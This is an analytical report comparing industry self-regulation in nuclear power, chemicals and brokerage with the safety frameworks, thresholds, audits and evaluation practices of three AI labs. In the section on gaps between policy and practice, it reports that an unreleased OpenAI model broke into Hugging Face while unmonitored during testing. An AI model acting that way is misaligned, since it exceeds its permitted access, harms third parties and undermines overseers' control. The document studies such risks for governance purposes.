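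Self-regulation can also weaken the regulator it depends on. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) cut back one kind of management inspection in 1982 because the industry's own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), was doing something similar. In 2026 the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, defended a plan for fewer plant inspections partly by pointing to the industry's safety culture (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). Nieh described INPO's process as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

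The results look good. Rees judged INPO a success, and no American plant has had an accident like Three Mile Island since. But every utility with a reactor joined, so nobody can compare members with non-members, and the government also tightened its own rules after the accident. Meltdowns are so rare that a few decades without one are weak evidence. Unexpected shutdowns are better evidence because they happen often enough to count. Camacho cites a 1998 modelling study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which INPO's work led to fewer of these shutdowns and more time at full output.

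Those same figures suggest why utilities put up with the inspections. INPO's Jeff Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. A utility that runs its reactor more carefully saves much of that money, whatever other utilities do.

### Chemicals after Bhopal

In December 1984 a toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The public blamed all American chemical companies. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the industry's trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

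Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes covered procedures and left the results to each company. The pollution code, for example, required members to keep reducing their waste without saying by how much, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress once a year, and the chief executive signed the form. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so at the time of King and Lenox's study.

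King and Lenox tested whether members reduced their pollution faster than other companies. They could compare the two groups because federal law requires plants to report their toxic emissions whether or not their owners are members. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. For each year, they estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given line of business would normally emit, and scored each plant on the difference between its actual emissions and that estimate.

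King and Lenox found no sign that the programme had helped. The companies that joined were dirtier than others in their lines of business, and in the main comparison they improved more slowly. This gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant when the researchers allowed for permanent differences between companies, but that test had little power to detect a difference because it relied only on companies that joined or left during the period. It is safe to conclude that membership did not speed up improvement, but the evidence that it slowed improvement is weaker.

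Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half in those years, so an association that looked only at its own members could have claimed success. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) still presents results this way, reporting a 6% fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017 without giving figures for other companies.

Barnett and King offer a likely reason why companies stayed in Responsible Care even though it did so little to reduce pollution. They studied 92 industrial accidents that killed or injured someone in the United States between 1980 and 2000, along with the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations. For each accident, they measured how far the other companies' share prices departed from their expected value over the next five days.

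| Period | Average loss to other companies in the same line of business |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal | about 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care | about 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began | negligible |

On average over the whole period, a company lost about 1% when it had an accident itself. So after Bhopal, an accident at a competitor's plant cost a company roughly as much as one of its own. Once the programme existed, that shared penalty nearly disappeared, because accidents at member companies no longer did much damage to the rest of the industry. Members were no better protected than non-members from other companies' accidents.

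Barnett and King think communication did this. Members gave thousands of plant tours, paid for advertisements and helped one another respond to emergencies, so investors learned less from an accident. Barnett and King also checked whether investors were merely forgetting Bhopal and found no significant sign of it. Still, other things changed around 1990, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out all of them.

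These two studies give some reason to doubt that a shared reputation will make companies careful. The companies had a common interest in looking safe, and a programme that made them look safer satisfied that interest without making them pollute less.

Accidents may be an exception. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Members had 1.59 of these a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 for non-members, but riskier companies were also more likely to join. After correcting for that, the researchers estimated that the programme had prevented about three accidents a year per 100 member plants, a 69% reduction.

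That effect is large, but the evidence for it is weak. It is statistically significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds, and the estimate for fatal accidents alone isn't significant at any of them. The correction also assumes that the mix of pollutants a company emits affects its decision to join but has no direct effect on its accidents.

Their explanation is still plausible. Preventing accidents mostly takes management's attention and saves money on insurance and lawsuits, while cutting pollution takes new equipment and earns little. If they are right, a voluntary code works best when it requires things that are nearly worth doing anyway. For AI labs, that would include tests that catch embarrassing failures before customers do, but perhaps not a test that could delay a profitable model for months.

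### What outside certification added

The association decided in 2002 to require outside audits. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) describes the system, which started in 2005. Accredited firms audit a member's headquarters and a sample of its plants, and the member must renew its certificate every three years. The auditors check that the company has a management system for setting goals and following them up, but they do not set limits on emissions.

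Many critics had asked for outside checks of this kind, but researchers have not detected a benefit. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared members' plants with others before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. On average, certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so that study could have missed a modest improvement.

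Audits of management systems sometimes work. The Responsible Care certificate copied ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. In the two studies of that standard that Vidovic and colleagues consider the most systematic, certified plants cut their pollution more than uncertified ones. A third study found no link between certification and lower emissions. The results for Responsible Care therefore show that an industry can add an independent auditor with no measurable change in the harm, but they are not an argument against auditors in general.

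Responsible Care did not prevent government regulation either. According to figures cited by Vidovic and colleagues, laws and regulations covered 13% of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002. We would expect a smaller increase if companies regulate themselves to forestall laws, although nobody knows what Congress would have passed without the programme.

### Brokers and FINRA

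After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress allowed securities dealers to police themselves through associations supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The present association, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), was formed by a merger in 2007. It is close to being a branch of government, unlike the nuclear and chemical bodies. Brokerages that deal with the public generally have to join. FINRA writes rules, examines firms, and can fine them, suspend them or expel them from the business. The SEC approves its rules and can overturn its penalties.

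FINRA has an obvious conflict of interest because the industry it regulates pays for its work. To address this, public members must outnumber industry members on its board. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) reports that critics still object that public members can have conflicts of interest too, and that the board's priorities may drift as its membership changes.

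*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) lists the main complaints about FINRA's record. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring brokerages over investors, and whistleblowers say it does little about problem brokers at large firms. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. For example, a firm that saved $2 million a year by neglecting the rules and paid a $5 million fine every five years would come out $5 million ahead over each five-year period.

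FINRA has also gained the power to label a high-risk firm "restricted", as a warning to investors. It labelled no firms in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities disputes, judged that at least 13 brokerages qualified, based on customer complaints, regulatory trouble and brokers who had come from expelled firms.

The missing labels may have a more innocent explanation. FINRA's rule lets a firm that crosses the limits for the first time cut its staff to get back under them, so the threat of a label might lead firms to do so before FINRA applies one. SLCG also used public records, which would not show everything FINRA knew. Still, thirteen to zero is a large gap, and one would expect such a gap from a regulator that dislikes confronting the firms that fund it.

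FINRA has much greater powers than the chemical industry's self-regulatory program, but there is less evidence on whether it works. Nearly every brokerage has to join, so there is no group of non-members to compare with. The number of fines doesn't show whether FINRA works either, because a low number could result from honest brokers or lax enforcement.

### Why the nuclear body did better

| | Nuclear power (INPO) | Chemicals (Responsible Care) | Brokers (FINRA) |
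|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | About 27 | 130 to 160 members among some 1,500 companies in the 1990s | Roughly 3,000 |
| Shared reputation | Very strong | Strong after Bhopal, weaker once the programme began | Weaker, since most frauds do not threaten other firms |
| Ease of inspection | Good: few sites, with long visits by experts | Emissions are public, but the programme relied on self-assessment until 2005 | Good for trades and complaints, harder for bad advice |
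| Sanctions | Grades shown to peers, insurance costs, pressure on boards | Expulsion on paper, never used in the period studied | Fines, suspension, expulsion |
| Government backing | The NRC can close a plant | Pollution laws, but no agency enforced the codes | The SEC supervises FINRA directly |

We can't tell from three industries which of these five features matters most. After comparing their results with Rees's account of INPO, King and Lenox guessed that self-regulation needs penalties and that "informed outsiders" should impose them. Trade associations struggle to punish their members, partly because competition law limits what rivals may do to one another. Outsiders don't have that problem, but they have to know enough to spot a violation.

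FINRA complicates this theory. It has more formal power than INPO and works under a government agency, but its former enforcement chief thinks large firms can safely ignore it. The difference may be that members support strict enforcement when they fear each other's failures and prefer lenient enforcement when they don't. A utility has good reason to want INPO to be hard on other companies' badly run plants, because an accident at one could close its own. A broker loses little when a competitor cheats its customers.

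### How far this applies to three AI labs

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind look more like the nuclear industry than the chemical one if we consider only the number of companies. Each can watch the other two, and their three chief executives can meet in one room. NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* calls INPO unique because the industry gave it ample authority to pressure both individual members and the industry as a whole. Three companies could quickly give a shared body that kind of authority if they wanted to.

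AI labs compete much harder than utilities did, though. King and Lenox mention that government regulation reduced competition in the power industry when INPO was young. A utility didn't lose customers by teaching another how to avoid a shutdown. AI labs sell to the same businesses, and a rival can also learn from an elicitation method how to build a better model. INPO's visits work because other operators lend their own experts. An AI version might have to do without the people who understand frontier models best, or wait until they had left their labs.

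Whether the labs share a reputation is an open question, but Barnett and King's method could help answer it. Google DeepMind's parent company is publicly traded, so researchers could measure how its share price changes when Anthropic or OpenAI has an incident. In an older study that Barnett and King cite, General Motors lost more value than the company at fault when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars. But a failure at one AI lab might also send its customers to the other two. If the spillover did reach the 1.1% that chemical companies suffered after Bhopal, a company worth $1 trillion would lose about $11 billion. To avoid such a loss, it could spend heavily on testing, but it could also spend heavily on advertising.

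Outsiders need figures that do not come from the programme itself to tell those two responses apart. King and Lenox could do their study only because the law required members and non-members to report emissions in the same units. They warned that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI is one of them for now, because each lab mostly reports results from its own tests.

AI models also change too fast for INPO's old routine. A reactor changes little between visits, while a lab may release several major models in 17 months. INPO now also follows plants between visits. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), it collects data on components, power output and the number of events, and lets a utility compare its plants with the whole industry. AI lacks measures as stable as these. Nguyen and colleagues observe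 that models soon reach the top scores on existing tests and that a certificate is of little use once the system changes. They would have a standards body certify a lab's processes and its continuous monitoring instead of a single test result. That is sensible but incomplete, because Responsible Care certified processes too, and nobody could find an effect on emissions. A process certificate for AI would also need some measure of harm or near misses.

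Secrecy is another difficulty. INPO keeps its reports from the public, but government inspectors can read them and enter the plants. Outside testers get access to AI models at the lab's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time, as Nguyen and colleagues describe. The US government's testers at CAISI cannot shut down a lab. There are good reasons to keep some results secret. A test of how well a model can attack computer networks may produce information that is itself a national security asset, which no examination of a broker has done. A body holding such results from every lab would be a target for spies.

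The comparison with nuclear power is weakest for foreign and smaller AI developers. INPO could cover every American reactor, and customers could not switch to electricity from a Chinese one, whereas they can easily switch to a Chinese AI model. Even INPO is struggling to sign up new companies. In April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot scheme for new reactors belonged to its programme for suppliers, Camacho found. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit before the NRC had decided how to oversee small reactors. Start-ups have not yet seen any savings from INPO's help, and some regard it as more red tape. AI developers outside the three labs might well hold back for similar reasons.

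### The trouble with famous cases

All these bodies were formed after a disaster. Their records provide some evidence of how industries behave once the public has stopped trusting them, but very little about whether rivals will agree on strict rules beforehand, as the AI labs would be doing. Jennifer Nash, who studied environmental codes in American trade associations, found that associations had imposed them only in industries that people saw as unsafe, out of control or untrustworthy. There is hardly any record of industries that considered a code and dropped the idea.

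INPO is famous because it seems to have worked, but much of the praise comes from its own executives and from a regulator that now relies on it. Lesser-known programmes have had more mixed results. In the research that Vidovic and colleagues reviewed, ski resorts in a voluntary environmental scheme did no better than other resorts, and economists disagreed about whether a federal scheme for toxic chemicals had reduced pollution.

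The offshore oil industry did not copy the nuclear example in the thirty years before the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010. The commission that investigated the explosion cited INPO as a model. It warned that an industry's reputation, and perhaps its survival, depends on "its lowest-performing members", as quoted in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*. But the commission did not expect this common interest to be enough. Its chapter on the oil industry, *Changing Business as Usual*, concluded from the companies' record that they would not adequately reduce the risk of accidents without effective government oversight.

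## How far the labs' published policies and test reports already agree

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each wrote their own frontier safety policy without waiting for a disaster, whereas the nuclear and chemical industries wrote their codes after one. The policies agree most on which dangers to test for, less on what level of capability is too dangerous, and least on what a lab must do when a model reaches that level, which is roughly the order game theory predicts.

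### The three policies side by side

Anthropic revises its policy most often. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8, the fifth version of the year. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* page lists version 3.1, from April 17, 2026, as current. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, with its second version dated April 15, 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the existing framework mostly dates from 2023, and OpenAI's models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI was still classifying models under the existing framework.

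| | Anthropic (v3.4) | OpenAI (v2) | Google DeepMind (v3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research; misalignment |
| Test methods | No fixed tests; the company argues its case in a risk report every three to six months | Tests meant to draw out full ability, chosen by the company | Early-warning tests, followed by a broader assessment |
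| Thresholds | Two for weapons, one for each other category | "High" and "Critical" | "Critical" levels, with lower "tracked" levels in some domains |
| Consequences | Company plans, plus stricter recommendations that it will follow only under certain conditions | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Proportionate measures at tracked levels, stronger ones at critical levels |
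| Outside checks | Review of some risk reports; yearly audit of procedure | Four outside groups on site, in a pilot begun in November 2026 | Outside parties "where required or appropriate" |

All three labs test whether their models can help with biological and chemical weapons, and whether they can speed up AI research. Their lists of other risks differ. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, although *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted cyber operations among the risks covered by the policy's 2025 version. Only Google DeepMind names manipulation in its main policy.

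In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit Californian and European law, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation". The new document has risk tiers for cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. This list is much closer to Google DeepMind's than the Preparedness Framework's list is.

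### What METR counted

METR has compared the industry's policies since August 2024. Its staff divide a policy into nine elements, quote the passages that belong to each, and count how many companies include them. These are the totals for twelve companies in December 2025:

| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 |
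| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Timing of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Drawing out a model's full ability in tests | 7 |

The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contained all nine elements, as did those of Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42.

The wider industry agrees less than it used to. Every policy that METR studied in 2024 set capability thresholds, which give such policies their force. By December 2025 more companies had published policies, but those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA set no such thresholds. A shared standard open to everyone could easily be weakened in the same way.

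The count is limited because it records only whether a policy contains an element, not how much that element demands. A promise to halt development immediately and a promise to halt if every competitor does the same would both count as conditions for halting. METR warns that each policy is distinct and that some differ substantially. Its December 2025 edition also predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, which changed Anthropic's conditions for halting.

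### Different baselines, different thresholds

The labs use different baselines to measure how much a model helps with weapons. OpenAI compares the model with the tools of 2021, Google DeepMind with no generative AI, and Anthropic, for its higher weapons threshold, with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The choice of baseline matters less as models improve, but it can decide a borderline case.

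The labs also disagree about what makes a model's weapons ability extreme. Anthropic's higher threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches it by giving a well-funded team expertise that the team would otherwise have to get by recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. OpenAI's highest level, Critical, also covers new threats, but a model can also reach it by running laboratory equipment and completing the production of a regulated biological agent with no human help. A model that did this with a known agent would reach OpenAI's Critical level but only Anthropic's lower threshold.

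Thresholds for AI research diverge further. Anthropic's applies if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It also applies if AI seems to have doubled the rate of progress, or if the company expects it to. Anthropic illustrates doubling with a baseline in which effective computing power grows ninefold a year. At twice the rate, it would grow 81-fold, because two years of growth would fit into one. To reach the Critical level in OpenAI's framework on speed, a company would have to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. A company whose rate of progress had tripled would therefore cross Anthropic's threshold on speed alone, but not OpenAI's Critical one.

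Anthropic has already had to clarify its definition twice. In July 2026 it added that the threshold does not apply if progress is constant or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. For example, if human researchers alone would now advance at half the old pace and AI restores the old pace, research is twice as fast as it would be without AI, but the threshold has not been crossed. Anthropic admits that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". Since Anthropic has had this much trouble defining a threshold for its own use, three companies are unlikely to agree on a definition quickly.

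### Promises that depend on rivals

The labs' promises to pause development have grown weaker and more alike. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Since February 2026, the company has separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to alone.

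Some of Anthropic's commitments depend on its competitors' progress and safeguards. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until it can too. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

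This is how a player behaves in an assurance game, cooperating if the others will. But Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and that one company's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". Common tests would supply some of that information, so the conditional promise gives Anthropic a reason to want them. Without them, the condition may never be met, even if every lab behaves well.

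OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes safeguards mandatory on paper but doesn't specify how good they must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objected that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify the level of assurance, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The criticism seems fair, since a lab that decides for itself when a risk is small enough can meet almost any rule.

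Security is the one area where two labs at least use the same scale, though their commitments differ. The research institute RAND grades the protection of model weights, the files that contain a trained model, by the strength of the attackers it should withstand. Google DeepMind now aims for a "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes this as RAND's level 2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. For models that could help to create new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends roughly level 4 to the whole industry, but promises only to keep its own protections at least as strong as its existing standard. Since May 2025, that standard has not covered attacks by sophisticated insiders.

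### What the test reports have in common

The clearest recent comparison is on cyberattacks. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber abilities of any models it had released. Mythos 5.1 did much better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all of Anthropic's cyber tests, including ExploitBench, ExploitGym, OSS-Fuzz and a test on Firefox 147. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so these scores triggered no requirements under it.

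On the same day, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had met the Critical cyber threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Google DeepMind's framework also covers cyberattacks, so two of the three labs would have had a threshold for assessing such a model.

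But Anthropic did not release its model's cyber abilities to everyone either. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Any customer can use Fable, which has strong cyber and biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore more similar in practice than their policies suggest, because both restrict dangerous cyber abilities even though only OpenAI's policy names a level at which it must.

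Tests for biological weapons, by contrast, look more alike than they are. Anthropic judged that its September models met its lower weapons threshold but not its higher one. For an earlier pair of models, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) cites the Virology Capabilities Test as evidence on the lower threshold. The test is a set of questions about laboratory work, and the non-profit Center for AI Safety contributed to it. Because outsiders wrote it, other labs could use it without adopting a rival's method.

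LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions, came closest to being a test that all three labs shared. METR notes that Anthropic used it on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In their 2025 reports, OpenAI and Google also used LAB-Bench questions about laboratory protocols. Google kept them as multiple-choice questions, while OpenAI rewrote them to require short written answers. Guessing helps much more on multiple-choice questions, so the two labs' scores are not comparable.

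The labs also used their results differently. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic considered a public quiz alongside trials with novices and a test of how far the model could automate acquiring a pathogen. A common quiz is useful for comparing models, but each lab would still weigh the results against evidence its rivals cannot see.

### Who checks

The labs are starting to share evaluators faster than they are sharing tests. METR tested how well Anthropic's September models could do AI research, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the November system card, lists a METR report on the newer model in its table of contents. METR is also one of four groups, with Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, that assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). If METR uses the same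 methods at both companies, it could produce comparable results without any agreement between them.

OpenAI's rules for the pilot include disclosure of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, a way to settle disputes, and time for the company to respond to the assessors' findings before publication. Anthropic's rules for reviewers of its risk reports are stricter about financial interests. Neither a reviewing organisation nor the people doing the work may have a financial interest in the company, and the individuals may not have close personal relationships with its staff. Anthropic asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days and lets them criticise the company, provided they reveal no confidential information.

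Anthropic must commission a full outside review only if a risk report covers a model past the company's AI research threshold and omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would need. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can ask for a review in other cases. A separate yearly audit checks whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether it judged the risk correctly. Responsible Care's auditors in the chemical industry worked the same way. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally make the final decision about risk. If that decision depends heavily on comparing Anthropic's models with riskier ones elsewhere, the board and the trust must also approve it.

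Google DeepMind promises the least. It commits to involving outsiders only "where required or appropriate", which lets the company decide when they are needed unless the law requires them.

### What similar wording can hide

A lab's practice can fall short of its published policy, as Anthropic found in 2024 when it reviewed its first year under its own policy. Anthropic (2026) reports that one round of tests was three days late, a minor lapse. More seriously, some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that the risk was minimal in every case, but a reader comparing the labs' policies that year would have assumed that it had carried out its tests in full.

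OpenAI had a more serious gap. During testing in 2026, one of its unreleased models broke into the AI company Hugging Face while OpenAI was not monitoring it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). If a lab underestimates a model, it may wrongly place the model below a threshold and not apply the safeguards that the threshold requires.

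Policies have also become harder to compare as labs replaced numbers with judgement. Anthropic's first policy set aside 1% of computing power for elicitation and required a sixfold buffer between a tested model and a dangerous one. The company dropped both figures in October 2024, arguing that specific methods go out of date and that nobody could yet calculate the right buffer. It also no longer names in advance the tests that decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The change may well produce better assessments, since a test chosen years earlier is often useless for a new model. But outsiders can only dispute a lab's judgement, not check it as they could have checked the 1% figure.

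### The AI Safety Index

Reviewers who look at more than the policies take a less favorable view. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies twice a year in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the summer edition, it gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, from published material and a questionnaire. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies in six domains covering 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

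| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, winter 2025 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Overall, summer 2026 | C+ | C | C |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- |

The three labs came first, second and third in both the overall ranking and the safety framework grades. Meta was fourth overall with a D+. Its framework contained all nine of METR's elements, but the reviewers gave it only a C-, which suggests that the presence of an element is weak evidence of its quality.

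The reviewers' main complaint about the leaders was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. They also found that policies sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision-making authority. At OpenAI, management can override the internal safety advisory group. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which internal body could stop a release without the executives' consent.

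The overall grades deserve less attention than they get. OpenAI fell from C+ to C with a score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. If all seven reviewers graded every domain and all domains counted equally, three or four slightly higher grades out of 42 would have kept it at C+. The institute has also added indicators on safety incidents and military use since the winter edition, and these may account for part of any change in the grades.

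Some of the indicators measure agreement with the institute. Companies get credit for answering its questionnaire and for endorsing a statement on superintelligence that it organised in October 2025. Others, such as watermarking and user privacy, have little to do with tests for catastrophic risk. The reviewers choose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects agreement among the seven reviewers or an average of A's and F's. The criticism about missing numbers is also open to dispute, given Anthropic's experience with its own numbers.

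The index has a more basic limitation as evidence of shared standards, because it measures how good a company's practices are, not whether they resemble other companies' practices. All three labs received a C+ for risk assessment, but they could have earned that grade with entirely different tests.

### What experts and executives say they want

There is much more agreement about what labs should do than there is in what they actually do. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) reports a survey sent to 92 experts from AI labs, universities and civil society, of whom 51 replied. They rated 50 statements about what labs should do and, on average, agreed with every one. About 98% agreed at least somewhat that labs should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous abilities, commission third-party audits, restrict unsafe uses and let people attack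 their models to find weaknesses.

The agreement was that strong partly because the statements were so general. Someone can favour third-party audits and still oppose a particular auditor, test or power to stop a release. The authors also chose whom to invite, and people who disliked the whole idea may have been less likely to answer.

In a later survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk et al., 2024), 76 experts judged how well 27 measures would work. They most consistently supported incident reporting and pre-release third-party audits and risk assessments. The experts included specialists in infrastructure, weapons and discrimination, so support for outside audits extends beyond people who work on AI safety. Neither survey could determine how much delay or lost revenue a lab should accept for an audit, and the labs' interests diverge on that question.

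The labs' leaders also sounded united in mid-2026. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed, within days of each other, keeping open the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But as the Future of Life Institute points out, a pause would require several well-funded companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time on identical terms that each could verify. No company offered to pause first, and the proposals did not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

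## Whether the same test gives the same answer in different hands

Suppose a model solves a hacking task in 10% of single attempts. If a lab allows ten independent attempts and counts at least one success as a pass, the model's chance of passing is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If two labs both set a threshold of 50%, the model would be above it at the lab that allows ten attempts but below it at the lab that allows a single attempt. The model would cross the threshold at seven attempts.

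For a single task, anyone who knows the number of attempts can convert between the success rate for one attempt and the success rate for several. That doesn't work for an average over many tasks. A model with a 10% average might always solve a tenth of the tasks and never solve the rest, in which case ten attempts would leave its score at 10%. To compare two labs' results, a reader needs the success rate on each task as well as the number of attempts.

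### Three institutes test one model

The most direct evidence on whether careful teams get the same result comes from governments. Nine countries and the European Union formed a network of public AI testing institutes in November 2024. Shortly before the network's first meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The network published the results (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

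One test, GSM8K, consists of grade-school maths problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and two of them used the same eight examples. The model still scored 89.9% in Singapore's run, 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4% in the US's. When the teams compared their code and transcripts, they found that their software differed in how it picked the answer out of the model's text and how long it let the model reason. After they fixed this, the score in Singapore's run rose to 96.2%.

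On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the institutes deliberately used different prompts:

| Institute | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| UK | No examples, basic instructions | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four examples, basic instructions | 77.5 |
| US | No examples, detailed instructions refined for this test, step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

Debugging could not close the gap this time, because nobody had made a mistake. The British score shows roughly what the model does when someone simply asks it, and the American score, obtained with refined prompts, is closer to what the model can do. A shared standard has to specify which of the two to measure. For dangerous abilities, it should measure what the model can do, since an attacker will also refine the prompts.

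These were easy public tests, and the experts met every week. Labs that test for biological weapons separately, with methods they don't publish, could get results that differ much more.

### What the later exercises could and could not show

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the network's second exercise, which looked at how results change with the language of the test and how well AI graders match human ones (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025). The third exercise, in July 2025, was larger. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its tests of fraud and data leaks in nine languages, and of hacking ability on two open-weight models.

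Neither part of the third exercise repeated the pilot's design. Singapore ran the main fraud and leakage tests, while the other institutes translated tasks and graded answers. The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the hacking tests from a common baseline, but then each changed different settings. That design can show which settings matter, but not whether three teams working separately get the same answer. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the roles of all ten members in the three published exercises and found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. The network's only evidence on independent repetition is therefore one pilot on one model.

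The hacking tests were less sensitive to changes in setup than the testers had expected. Changing the prompt or removing a single tool had no significant effect on success. Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, barely raised the success rate. The choice of test mattered most. With the standard prompt, the stronger model succeeded in 67.5% of its attempts on a test called Intercode but only 10.5% on Cybench, a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. Two labs that used different tests could therefore both truthfully report that they had tested for hacking ability, yet have results that can barely be compared.

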